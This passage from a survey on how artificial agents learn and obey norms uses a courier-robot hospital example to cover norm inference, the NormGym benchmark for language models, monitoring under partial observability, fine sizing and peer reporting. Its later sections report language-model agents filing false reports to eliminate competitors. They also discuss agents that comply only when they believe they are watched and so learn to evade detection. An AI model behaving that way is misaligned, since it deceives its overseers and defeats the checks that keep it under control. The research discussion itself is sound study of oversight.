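Cecconi and colleagues tested a simplified version of EMIL-A in a grid world whose agents colour the cells they stand on red, black or grey. One of an agent's goals is to interfere as little as possible with the colours around it. A red cell scores 2 points of interference for every black cell in view and 0.75 for every grey one. A black cell scores 2 for every red cell and 0.75 for every grey one, and a grey cell scores 0.75 for every red or black one. With four red, three black and two grey cells in view, red scores 7.5, black 9.5 and grey 5.25, so grey interferes least.

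The agents can also imitate their neighbours. Those that can recognise norms have the further goal of using the colour that the most salient norm prescribes, and they send each other messages such as "you must use grey".

The researchers averaged thirty runs for each condition. Without norm recognisers, every world ended up in a single colour, which could be any of the three. This makes sense because an agent surrounded by red cells causes no interference by adding another. With norm recognisers, the worlds contained more grey, and many settled on grey and one other colour. The share of two-colour worlds rose in proportion to the share of norm recognisers.

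Cecconi and colleagues conclude that imitation is enough to produce regularity but doesn't ensure that the result is socially desirable. Their simulation supports this conclusion better than it supports norm recognition as the remedy. It is unclear why the norm recognisers favoured grey, since their messages could prescribe any colour. They also had messages that the other agents lacked, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of recognising norms from the effect of communicating.

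In the 2009 simulations, Andrighetto and colleagues put a barrier between social settings so that agents could no longer move between them. They found that agents with a recognition module could then form new norms regardless of which actions were most frequent. A pure imitator could not do this, since it copies what is common.

### Learning from sanctions and from obedience

Other researchers dropped the requirement that somebody state the norm. Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu and colleagues had agents look for sanctioning signals, such as an angry shout, and work out which acts provoked them. The agents have to recognise displeasure but don't need to know the rule behind it beforehand.

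Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi, in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), object that this is difficult or even impossible when agents mostly comply. Their newcomer infers where other agents are going, then looks for places they always visit or always avoid on the way. This deals with one rival explanation for the empty ward. A courier that takes a detour around Ward 7 is evidence about the ward, unlike one that is just going to the laundry. The basic method assumes that nobody breaks a norm. Alcaraz notes that an extended version tolerates violations by counting them and applying a threshold, but Cranefield and colleagues say it needs too much memory for any domain of reasonable size.

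Cranefield and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence. They represent the world as a graph in which agents travel from node to node, and consider norms such as "never visit this node", "always visit it eventually" and "from here, go there next". For each candidate norm *N*, the newcomer keeps the odds that *N* holds rather than that there are no norms at all, and updates them after each observation:

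new odds = old odds × P(observation | *N*) / P(observation | no norms).

They use odds because the candidate norms overlap. If only two roads lead from a junction, a ban on one has the same effect as a duty to take the other. The candidates' probabilities therefore don't have to add up to 1, but the newcomer can still compare each candidate with the absence of norms.

### A worked update

Suppose couriers can travel from the pharmacy to Ward 9 by three equally convenient routes: through Ward 7, by the visitors' lift, or along the service corridor. The newcomer considers two candidate norms, "never enter Ward 7" and "never use the visitors' lift", and starts each at odds of 0.5.

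Some of its evidence comes from reactions. In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues set the chance that somebody notices a violation at 0.99, the chance that an observer then sanctions it at 0.99, and the chance of a punishment unrelated to any norm at 0.01. This gives the following probabilities:

| | Somebody reacts | Nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|
| The act violates the norm | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98 | 0.99 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.02 |
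| The act doesn't violate the norm | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The choice of route is evidence too. If agents obey a norm with probability *c*, then

P(route | *N*) = *c* × (chance of this route among the lawful ones) + (1 − *c*) × (chance of this route among all of them).

Let *c* be 0.7. The newcomer first sees a courier take the service corridor without reaction. If there are no norms, the chance of taking that route is 1/3. Under either candidate, only two routes are lawful, so the chance is 0.7 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.45, which is 1.35 times as high.

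It then sees another courier drive through Ward 7, and a nurse sounds an alarm. If Ward 7 is off limits, the chance that a courier takes this route is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, which is 0.3 times the chance without norms, but the alarm is 98 times as likely.

| | Never enter Ward 7 | Never use the visitors' lift |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of the corridor trip | × 1.35 | × 1.35 |
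| Effect of the route through Ward 7 | × 0.3 | × 1.35 |
| Effect of the alarm | × 98 | × 1 |
| Final odds | about 20 | about 0.9 |

The lawful trip raised both odds equally and couldn't tell the candidates apart. A single alarm did.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of obedience. If *c* is 0.99, the final odds are about 0.7 for the ward rule and 1.1 for the lift rule, so the newcomer suspects the wrong rule. A violation would then be as rare as an alarm sounded for no reason, so the newcomer can't tell which of the two it has seen. More alarms of this kind wouldn't help, because each leaves the odds of the ward rule almost unchanged. A newcomer that expects near-perfect obedience should therefore also assume that groundless punishment is much rarer than one step in a hundred.

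### How well the Bayesian method worked

Cranefield and colleagues tested their method on a random graph with 35 nodes. The learner observed the behaviour of an agent that knew the norms, then followed the norms with the highest odds. The researchers measured precision, the share of the learner's plans that complied with the real norms, and recall, the share of all compliant plans that the learner would consider.

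When agents broke the norms 1% of the time, precision rose only from 63% after one observation to 65% after twenty, while recall rose from 43% to 96%. The learner therefore mainly learned to recognize more of the lawful plans. About one in three of the plans it judged lawful still broke a norm, which is more than a hospital would accept from a courier. When agents broke the norms 30% of the time, precision after twenty observations was 67% and recall was 85%.

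The older methods did much worse. After twenty observations at the 1% rate, the sanction-based method had a recall of about 5%, and the plan-recognition method scored zero on both measures. Both inferred so many norms that they ruled out nearly everything that was allowed. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that their test used norms written in their own language, which may have disadvantaged the older methods.

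Their learner also needs information about which routes other agents could have taken and where those agents were going. It assumes that any sanction immediately follows the violation, and it gives every signal equal weight. They suggest that a future version could give less weight to signals from a bystander who often objects to trustworthy agents.

A related method replaces a fixed rate of obedience with a model of how other agents plan. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan have each learner assume that the others comply with the norms and are certain of them, so it doesn't have to infer what the others believe about the norms. They acknowledge that the others may be just as uncertain as the learner. Two new couriers that avoid the visitors' lift out of caution could each take the other's behaviour as evidence of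 a rule, and so convince each other of a norm that nobody issued.

### Can a newcomer always recognise the norms?

A Bayesian learner may become more and more confident without ever being certain. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, ask when certainty is possible. Their newcomer knows a finite list of normative systems, one of which is in force. It sees only part of what happens, and it never sees the norms themselves. They pose two problems:

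- **NC1:** Will the newcomer always recognise which system is in force, however it behaves? This requires a number *k* such that any history of at least *k* steps looks, to the newcomer, compatible only with the actual system.
- **NC2:** Can the newcomer find a way to recognise it? This requires only that at least one possible history has that property.

A yes to NC1 implies a yes to NC2, but NC2, the weaker property, is harder to check. A program can decide NC1 in polynomial time, measured by the number of states in the system and the candidate norms. NC2 is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but no known method solves it in polynomial time.

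NC1 fails exactly when the actual system and some rival can run forever while looking the same to the newcomer. A program can run two systems side by side and search for such a pair of histories, and the number of pairs of states is manageable. NC2 is harder to check because the program must track the set of states the newcomer still considers possible, and the number of such sets grows exponentially.

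In one of their examples, the answer to both problems is no. The example uses producers and consumers, but it works equally well with a pharmacy hatch that hands out one box at a time. The pharmacy serves couriers either in order of their numbers, starting again after the last, or in order of arrival. All the couriers ask for a box at the start, and each asks again as soon as it receives one. The newcomer sees only who is waiting.

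Under the number rule, the pharmacy serves courier 1, then courier 2, and so on up to the newcomer, then returns to courier 1. The order is the same under the arrival rule, because courier 1 goes to the back of the queue after its turn. The newcomer therefore can't learn which rule the pharmacy follows just by watching.

Huang and colleagues describe two ways to fix this. The first is to let the newcomer cancel its request and ask again, so that it can find out which rule is in force. Under the arrival rule it loses its place and other couriers go before it, while under the number rule its turn still comes straight after that of the last numbered courier. The answer to NC2 is then yes, but the answer to NC1 is no, because the newcomer might never cancel. The second is for the hospital to change the norm so that it is easier to recognise. If the number rule moves forward two places at a time,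 the two orders differ and the newcomer learns which rule is in force however it behaves.

Not knowing which rule is in force can matter even when it currently makes no visible difference. The pharmacy's two rules have the same effect only while everybody keeps asking. A courier that leaves the queue to recharge will lose its place under one rule but not the other.

These results concern norms that every agent obeys, so the newcomer never sees a violation or a sanction. Huang and colleagues leave breakable norms to future work.

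### NormGym

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether current language models can learn unknown norms by taking part in a community. The model controls a newcomer in a grid world laid out as one of ten places, including a café and a clothing store. The newcomer has to reach two goals in turn, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community has six to ten agents, counting the newcomer, and simple planning programs control the others.

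The newcomer sees the whole layout, everybody's position, actions and social group, and a red X on any agent that has just broken the norm. If the newcomer itself breaks the norm, it also loses some of its reward. It does not see the norm. The researchers wrote 50 arbitrary norms, so that a model couldn't succeed by recalling familiar customs:

- 12 access norms restrict where an agent may go, for example which door it may leave by.
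- 11 procedure norms govern how or when it moves, such as the direction in which it must circulate.
- 16 coordination norms prescribe the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag.
- 11 allocation norms govern shared resources, for example the order in which agents may claim seats.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it records what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. The researchers then freeze its final belief and test it with new starting points and goals, in the same layout and in an unfamiliar one. They designed each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A joint success means that the newcomer reached both goals without breaking the norm.

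| Newcomer | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout | Task success, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
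| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its joint success by nearly 47 percentage points, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. The human row covers 25 of the norms and reports the best performance on each, so it shows that people can solve the tasks but not how well an average person would do. Two reinforcement learners, each trained on one norm at a time for a million steps, scored 8.0% and 12.7% in the familiar layout and only 2% in a new one.

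Opus 5 scored 69.4% on access norms but 30.3% on allocation norms, which can require tracking who is using what and in which order.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model was just copying its neighbours. They took the eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100% and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight. This is good evidence that it could tell a norm from a shared habit, though only for norms on which it already had a perfect score.

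The models made poor use of what they saw happen to other agents. Their stated beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after seeing lawful behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 moves that would have broken this rule, all without sanction, but gave up the belief only after its own move was penalised. With the probabilities that Cranefield and colleagues used, one unpunished violation divides the odds that a norm is in force by about 50, so two or three such moves should have been enough to abandon the belief. By contrast, the human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

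Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some norms and tested it on others of the same type. Practice in choosing lawful actions and judging other agents' moves raised its joint success from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour. A larger model might gain more, but they did not test this.

NormGym makes the newcomer's task easier than it would be in a hospital. It has one norm, which never changes. Everybody can see every sanction at once, and each learning period includes at least one agent that breaks the norm.

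### When nobody breaks the rule

In a hospital where violations are rare, the newcomer may never see one. It can still learn from obedience, but slowly. In the earlier example, each trip that avoids Ward 7 multiplies the odds that the ward rule is in force by 1.35. After ten such trips, the odds have risen from 0.5 to about 10, which is half of what they were after one lawful trip and one alarm.

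Even this slow learning requires knowing what couriers would do without a rule. The factor of 1.35 is based on the assumption that they would cross Ward 7 on a third of their trips. If a steep ramp keeps them out anyway, a newcomer that doesn't know about the ramp will wrongly count every detour as evidence of a norm. Similarly, if the hospital lifts the ban but the couriers keep avoiding the ward out of habit, a robot that arrives the next day will infer from their behaviour that the ban is still in force.

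The newcomer could test the rule by driving into Ward 7. This may be the quickest way to learn a rule with a mild sanction, such as which side of the corridor to use. It is a bad way to learn about a quarantine, because the robot would already be carrying the infection by the time it learned the rule. NormGym's models tend to learn mostly from their own violations, which would be a serious drawback in a hospital.

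The test may also be inconclusive. When enforcement is nearly perfect, entering without a sanction is strong evidence that there is no rule. But if the chance of a sanction is only 0.4, as it was with the hospital's log-reading program, the absence of one multiplies the odds that the rule exists by about 0.6. A courier that started at odds of 10 to 1 would still be at 6 to 1, and would have to enter several more times to be reasonably sure.

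A cautious newcomer can instead obey the most likely candidate norms, as Cranefield and colleagues' learner does, even when there is probably no norm. But it then also obeys rules that don't exist, and its own conduct never gives it a reason to stop. It can reduce this problem by asking the infection-control office about the rules that block its deliveries, or by looking for a lawful test, as the courier at the pharmacy hatch did when it cancelled its request. The hospital can help by staging violations during a newcomer's first day, with a clean robot, an empty ward and a nurse ready to sound the alarm.

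## Norms whose violations are not always detected

A hospital can punish a courier robot for entering Ward 7 only if it finds out about the entry. When the robot was deciding whether to comply, the chance of punishment represented everything the hospital might find out. That chance depends on what the hospital's sensors record and what the hospital can infer from the records. The hospital also has to avoid punishing robots that obeyed.

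### What a monitor can establish

A monitor is whatever an institution uses to observe agents and check their conduct against its norms. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, define it in terms of runs, which are complete courses of events. A norm is a set of acceptable runs. A monitor *m* assigns to each run *r* a set *m*(*r*), which contains every run that could have happened as far as the monitor can tell. It then gives one of three verdicts:

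- Violation, if every run in *m*(*r*) breaks the norm.
- Compliance, if every run in *m*(*r*) obeys it.
- Indifference, if some runs break it and others obey it.

A monitor is sound for a norm if every violation it reports is real, and complete if it reports every real violation. If it is both, Bulling and colleagues call it sufficient.

Suppose the hospital has a sensor that registers when a courier enters Ward 7, and a separate record of whether the ward is under quarantine. Neither is sufficient alone, but together they are:

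| What happened | Sensor alone | Quarantine record alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier entered during quarantine | Indifference | Indifference | Violation |
| Courier entered an open ward | Indifference | Compliance | Compliance |
| Courier stayed out during quarantine | Compliance | Indifference | Compliance |
| Courier stayed out of an open ward | Compliance | Compliance | Compliance |

Combining two monitors keeps only the runs that neither rules out. Here each monitor leaves two possibilities and the combination leaves one. In general, a monitor that sorts runs into classes can fully enforce a norm only if the runs in each class all obey it or all violate it. The combination above can't fully enforce the norm if the quarantine begins halfway through the morning and the sensor doesn't record times, because an entry at eight o'clock then looks the same as one at ten.

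Checking whether a monitor is sufficient is PSPACE-complete when the norm and the monitor are formulas of temporal logic. Bulling and colleagues prove that the problem stays in the same class when a designer has to choose which of several monitors to combine. They also prove that all such monitors are sound, but the proof assumes that a monitor never rules out what really happened. A noisy camera can break this assumption. If it misreads the number on a robot, the hospital may accuse a courier robot that was never near the ward.

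### Replacing a norm with one the hospital can monitor

Extra sensors are sometimes too expensive or impossible to install. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) therefore keep the monitor as it is and change the norm. They describe a monitor as a set of yes-or-no tests it can run on the current state, and look for the norm closest to the original that those tests can check.

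In one example, the speed limit on a stretch of road is 60 mph, and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. A speed camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. The closest norm it can enforce forbids driving at 80, so drivers who do 70 break the real limit without being caught.

The method narrows a prohibition's triggering condition and forbidden act to cases the monitor can be sure of, and widens its deadline to cover every case in which the norm might have lapsed. Suppose Ward 7 has two doors and the hospital's only camera faces the east one. The camera shows whether a courier enters by that door and whether there is quarantine tape across it. The tape is up only during a quarantine, but staff sometimes put it up late or take it down early.

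| Part of the norm | Original | Closest version the camera can check |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Ward 7 is under quarantine | The tape is up |
| Forbidden act | Entering by either door | Entering by the east door |
| Deadline | The ward reopens | The tape is down |

Every violation of the second norm is also a violation of the first, so the hospital never punishes a courier unfairly. Alechina and colleagues prove that their construction is optimal in that no other norm with this guarantee, written in terms of the same questions, misses fewer violations. The computation can take exponential time, and they show that the problem is hard enough to make a much faster general method unlikely.

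The narrow norm puts fairness to the accused first, which makes sense if the penalty is harsh. It is a less obvious choice for a quarantine, where an undetected entry could infect other wards. The hospital could use the narrow norm to decide on fines and still send someone to inspect any courier that might have entered.

The hospital would do better to tell the robots the original rule than the one it really enforces. Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms are enforced so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. But a courier that weighs the delivery against the fine would respond by using the west door. Even if the hospital announces the original rule, couriers that watch who gets punished may work out which rule is enforced.

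### Inferring acts that nobody saw

Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, have the monitor reason about what happened between observations, without changing the norm or the cameras. Their robots move between offices, and a norm forbids moving into an occupied one. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. If a robot was in one office and a camera later records it leaving another, the monitor works out which moves could have taken it there. If only one move is possible, the monitor treats it as observed.

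Sometimes several moves are possible but all are forbidden. The monitor can then infer that the robot broke the norm, but not how. For cases like this, Criado and Such suggest presuming that the robot committed the least serious of the possible violations.

In the hospital, one camera might record a courier east of Ward 7 at ten o'clock and another record it west of the ward a minute later. If every other route takes at least five minutes, the courier must have gone through the ward. If it could also have taken a shortcut through Ward 9, and both wards were under quarantine, it must have entered one of them illegally.

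Criado and Such simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The table shows the share of violations that the monitor detected:

| Corridors with cameras | Observation only | Inference, act known | Inference, act unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

With cameras in 60% of the corridors, inference detected 81% of violations, slightly more than observation alone detected with cameras in 80%, so inference can replace many cameras. These figures are for a fast approximate method. An exhaustive search did about as well in small buildings but is too slow for large ones.

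The simulated robots moved at random, so the results don't show how well the method works against robots that choose routes to avoid the cameras. The monitor also needs a correct map. If the hospital opens a new lift between the east and west corridors and nobody adds it to the map, the monitor will wrongly report that every courier using the lift drove through Ward 7.

### How large a fine must be when there are false alarms

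Suppose a courier gains *G* by violating the norm instead of obeying it, before counting fines. The hospital fines violators with probability *p* and compliers with probability *q*, and the fine is *F*. The courier expects

- *G* − *pF* if it violates the norm, and
- −*qF* if it complies.

It has no reason to violate the norm if −*qF* ≥ *G* − *pF*. Rearranging gives (*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ *G*, so if *p* is greater than *q*, the fine must be at least

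*F* = *G* / (*p* − *q*).

With *G* = 6, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1, the minimum fine is 6/0.4 = 15. Without false alarms it would be 12. The table keeps *G* and *p* fixed and varies *q*:

| Chance of fining a complier | Minimum fine | Expected loss of a complier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 24 |
| 0.5 | No fine is enough | – |

How strongly a fine deters the courier depends on the difference between the two probabilities. If the hospital is as likely to fine a courier for staying out as for going in, the fine gives the courier no reason to stay out. Raising the fine to make up for poor monitoring also hurts the robots that obey. At *q* = 0.3, an obedient courier expects to lose 9 each time the norm applies, more than the delivery is worth, and its maker might reasonably withdraw it from the hospital. Letting a nurse take the box at the door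 would allow a smaller fine, because *G* then falls from 6 to 2 and a fine of 5 is enough at *q* = 0.1.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, derive the same condition for courts that sometimes convict the innocent and acquit the guilty. The two errors weaken deterrence equally for someone who cares only about expected gains. In the hospital example, cutting *q* from 0.1 to 0 lowers the minimum fine to 12, and so does raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6. For someone who dislikes risk, wrongful punishment weakens deterrence more than wrongful acquittal does. Wrongful punishment also had the larger effect in two laboratory experiments where participants chose whether to steal from others, and differences in expected utility explained the whole gap.

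One kind of false alarm may not weaken deterrence. Rizzolli and Stanca cite Henrik Lando's argument that this is true of punishing the wrong person for a crime that did occur. If a courier risks a fine for another robot's entry whether or not it enters too, that risk adds the same expected loss to both choices and cancels out. The hospital then needs a fine of only *G*/*p*, or 12. The formula with *q* applies to false alarms that a courier can avoid by violating the norm, or that become an ordinary fine if it does.

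The condition also assumes that the courier has correct beliefs about *p* and *q*. Its choice depends on its own estimates, while the hospital sets the fine using the true values. If the courier believes that *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.2, only a fine of 30 would deter it, so the hospital's correctly calculated fine of 15 fails. An obedient courier can learn *q* from the fines it wrongly receives, but it can learn *p* only from other robots' violations or from what the hospital tells it. A hospital therefore has a reason to publish its detection rate if its monitors are good and to withhold it if they are poor.

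### Agents that report one another

The agents can also do the monitoring themselves. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) proposes using the fees that agents pay for the system's services to reward them for monitoring one another. This saves the institution the cost of monitoring, but the institution then depends on what the agents choose to report.

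In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested how language models use such a system. They simulated three competitive settings: marketers competing for attention on social media, chatbots competing for users' votes, and fishing companies sharing a lake. Each simulation ran for up to 15 rounds. The agents knew the norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and could report each other. Agents that the system removed earned nothing afterwards.

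Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. The researchers fine-tuned some of the bad agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They gave the others prompts at three levels of explicitness, from an instruction to win at all costs to an instruction to use reports as a weapon. With four types of bad agent in three settings, there were 12 combinations, and the researchers ran each with eight random seeds.

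They compared five ways of handling reports:

- **Naive:** the system removes any agent that another agent reports.
- **Checked:** a small language model examines the reported agent's recent actions, and the system removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire:** this works like Checked, but the system also removes an agent whose report fails the check.
- **RepVote:** the system weights each report by the reporter's record, and checks a reported agent once the reports against it add up to enough.
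- **EscRepVote:** this works like RepVote, but each further false report costs the reporter more than the last.

Under RepVote, an agent with *v* valid and *f* false reports has a reputation of (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*). A new agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough for its first report to trigger a check. EscRepVote replaces *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), where *k* sets the severity. For example, a courier with one valid report and two false ones has a reputation of 3/6 = 0.5 under RepVote, so two reports from such couriers would trigger a check. Under EscRepVote with *k* = 3, its reputation is 3/13 ≈ 0.23, so three reports would be needed.

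The naive system worked poorly because the bad agents abused it. In the social media and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that these reports were also self-interested, since an agent gains from removing a competitor that really is overfishing.

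They scored each system by comparing the share of violators it removed with the share of compliant agents it removed over the rounds. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

| System | Social media, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Lowest of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
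| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in 8 of them it needed less computation for checking than Checked did. Backfire did best against chatbots explicitly instructed to abuse the system, scoring 6.83, but it also removed good agents that made honest mistakes. An institution that doesn't know what kind of bad agents it will face therefore has good reason to choose EscRepVote.

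The two shares in this score correspond to *p* and *q* in the deterrence condition. A system that removes agents at random has *p* = *q*, so no penalty it threatens will deter anyone. The experiment measured which agents each system removed, but not whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents behave better. The labels for violators came from a language model, which agreed with a more expensive one on 81–89% of agents. Ye and Steinhardt did not include agents that try to fool the model that checks the reports.

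### Does training produce compliance only when someone is watching?

A courier that weighs the fine against the value of the delivery has no reason to obey when it is sure that nobody is watching, because the probability of detection, *p*, is then 0. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in *Norms at a Price* that training by reward cannot show that a courier has learned to obey even then.

Suppose one courier always stays out of quarantined wards, while another stays out only when it thinks someone might score its behaviour. Training can reward or penalise only behaviour that somebody scores. If the second courier correctly recognises every scored situation, the two behave identically in those situations and receive the same rewards, so training cannot favour the first. We can be sure only that both have learned that entering is penalised when someone notices.

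Baum and colleagues say that secret tests don't solve the problem, because a test whose result affects training is another scored situation, which the courier may learn to recognise. They add that repeated correction can make the problem worse. If developers penalise only the entries they detect, they select for couriers that avoid detection, whether or not those couriers stay out.

Baum and colleagues claim only that scored behaviour cannot settle which of the two policies training tends to produce. They leave open whether trained agents in fact obey only conditionally. The argument doesn't apply to NoA and normative KGP agents, which obey because of explicit rules that don't mention detection, as anyone with access to the program can check. A hospital that wants unconditional obedience could buy a courier whose decisions about quarantine come from such rules, even if the courier learned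 to drive by trial and error.

Castelfranchi took the opposing view that an agent which has internalised a norm needs no monitor, because it can hardly avoid noticing its own violations. Rizzolli and Stanca report that most legal scholars and philosophers similarly think people tend to follow the law because it is the right thing to do, with little regard for the sanction. They also cite experimental evidence that threatening a sanction may crowd out voluntary obedience. If that is true of artificial agents too, heavy monitoring could weaken their disposition to comply without it.

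Baum and colleagues reject internalisation as a basis for safety. They argue that nobody could certify it, and that even a certified disposition would leave the machine as the final authority over its own conduct whenever nobody was watching. They would regiment the most important prohibitions, meaning they would make violation impossible. They accept that this won't work for norms that need case-by-case interpretation, such as a ban on misleading people, and that something like a disposition may be unavoidable there. Even for Ward 7, internalisation would remove only deliberate violations. A courier that has internalised the ban can still misread the sign, so the hospital would need monitoring to catch mistakes.

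To find out which kind of courier it has, the hospital would have to vary only what the robots believe about detection. It could let some of them learn that the corridor logs are off for the week, give every robot urgent deliveries for Ward 7 so that all have a reason to enter, and secretly count entries. If entries rise as the believed chance of detection falls, compliance is conditional. If entries stay at zero, that is evidence of internalisation, but only as strong as the evidence that the robots really believed nobody was watching. The hospital should also keep the results out of any later training, so that the robots can't learn to recognise the test.

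The experiments on human rule-following described earlier don't meet this standard. The researchers recorded every choice, so the results can't show what participants would have done if they were sure nobody would ever know.

If researchers could show from a trained courier's internals that its estimate of being watched has no influence on whether it enters, they would have a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on a successful deception. Baum and colleagues caution that researchers usually validate such methods against observed behaviour, which brings back the original problem. Researchers can instead validate them on models deliberately built to comply only when watched, but a method that works on those may miss a model that learned to do so through ordinary training.
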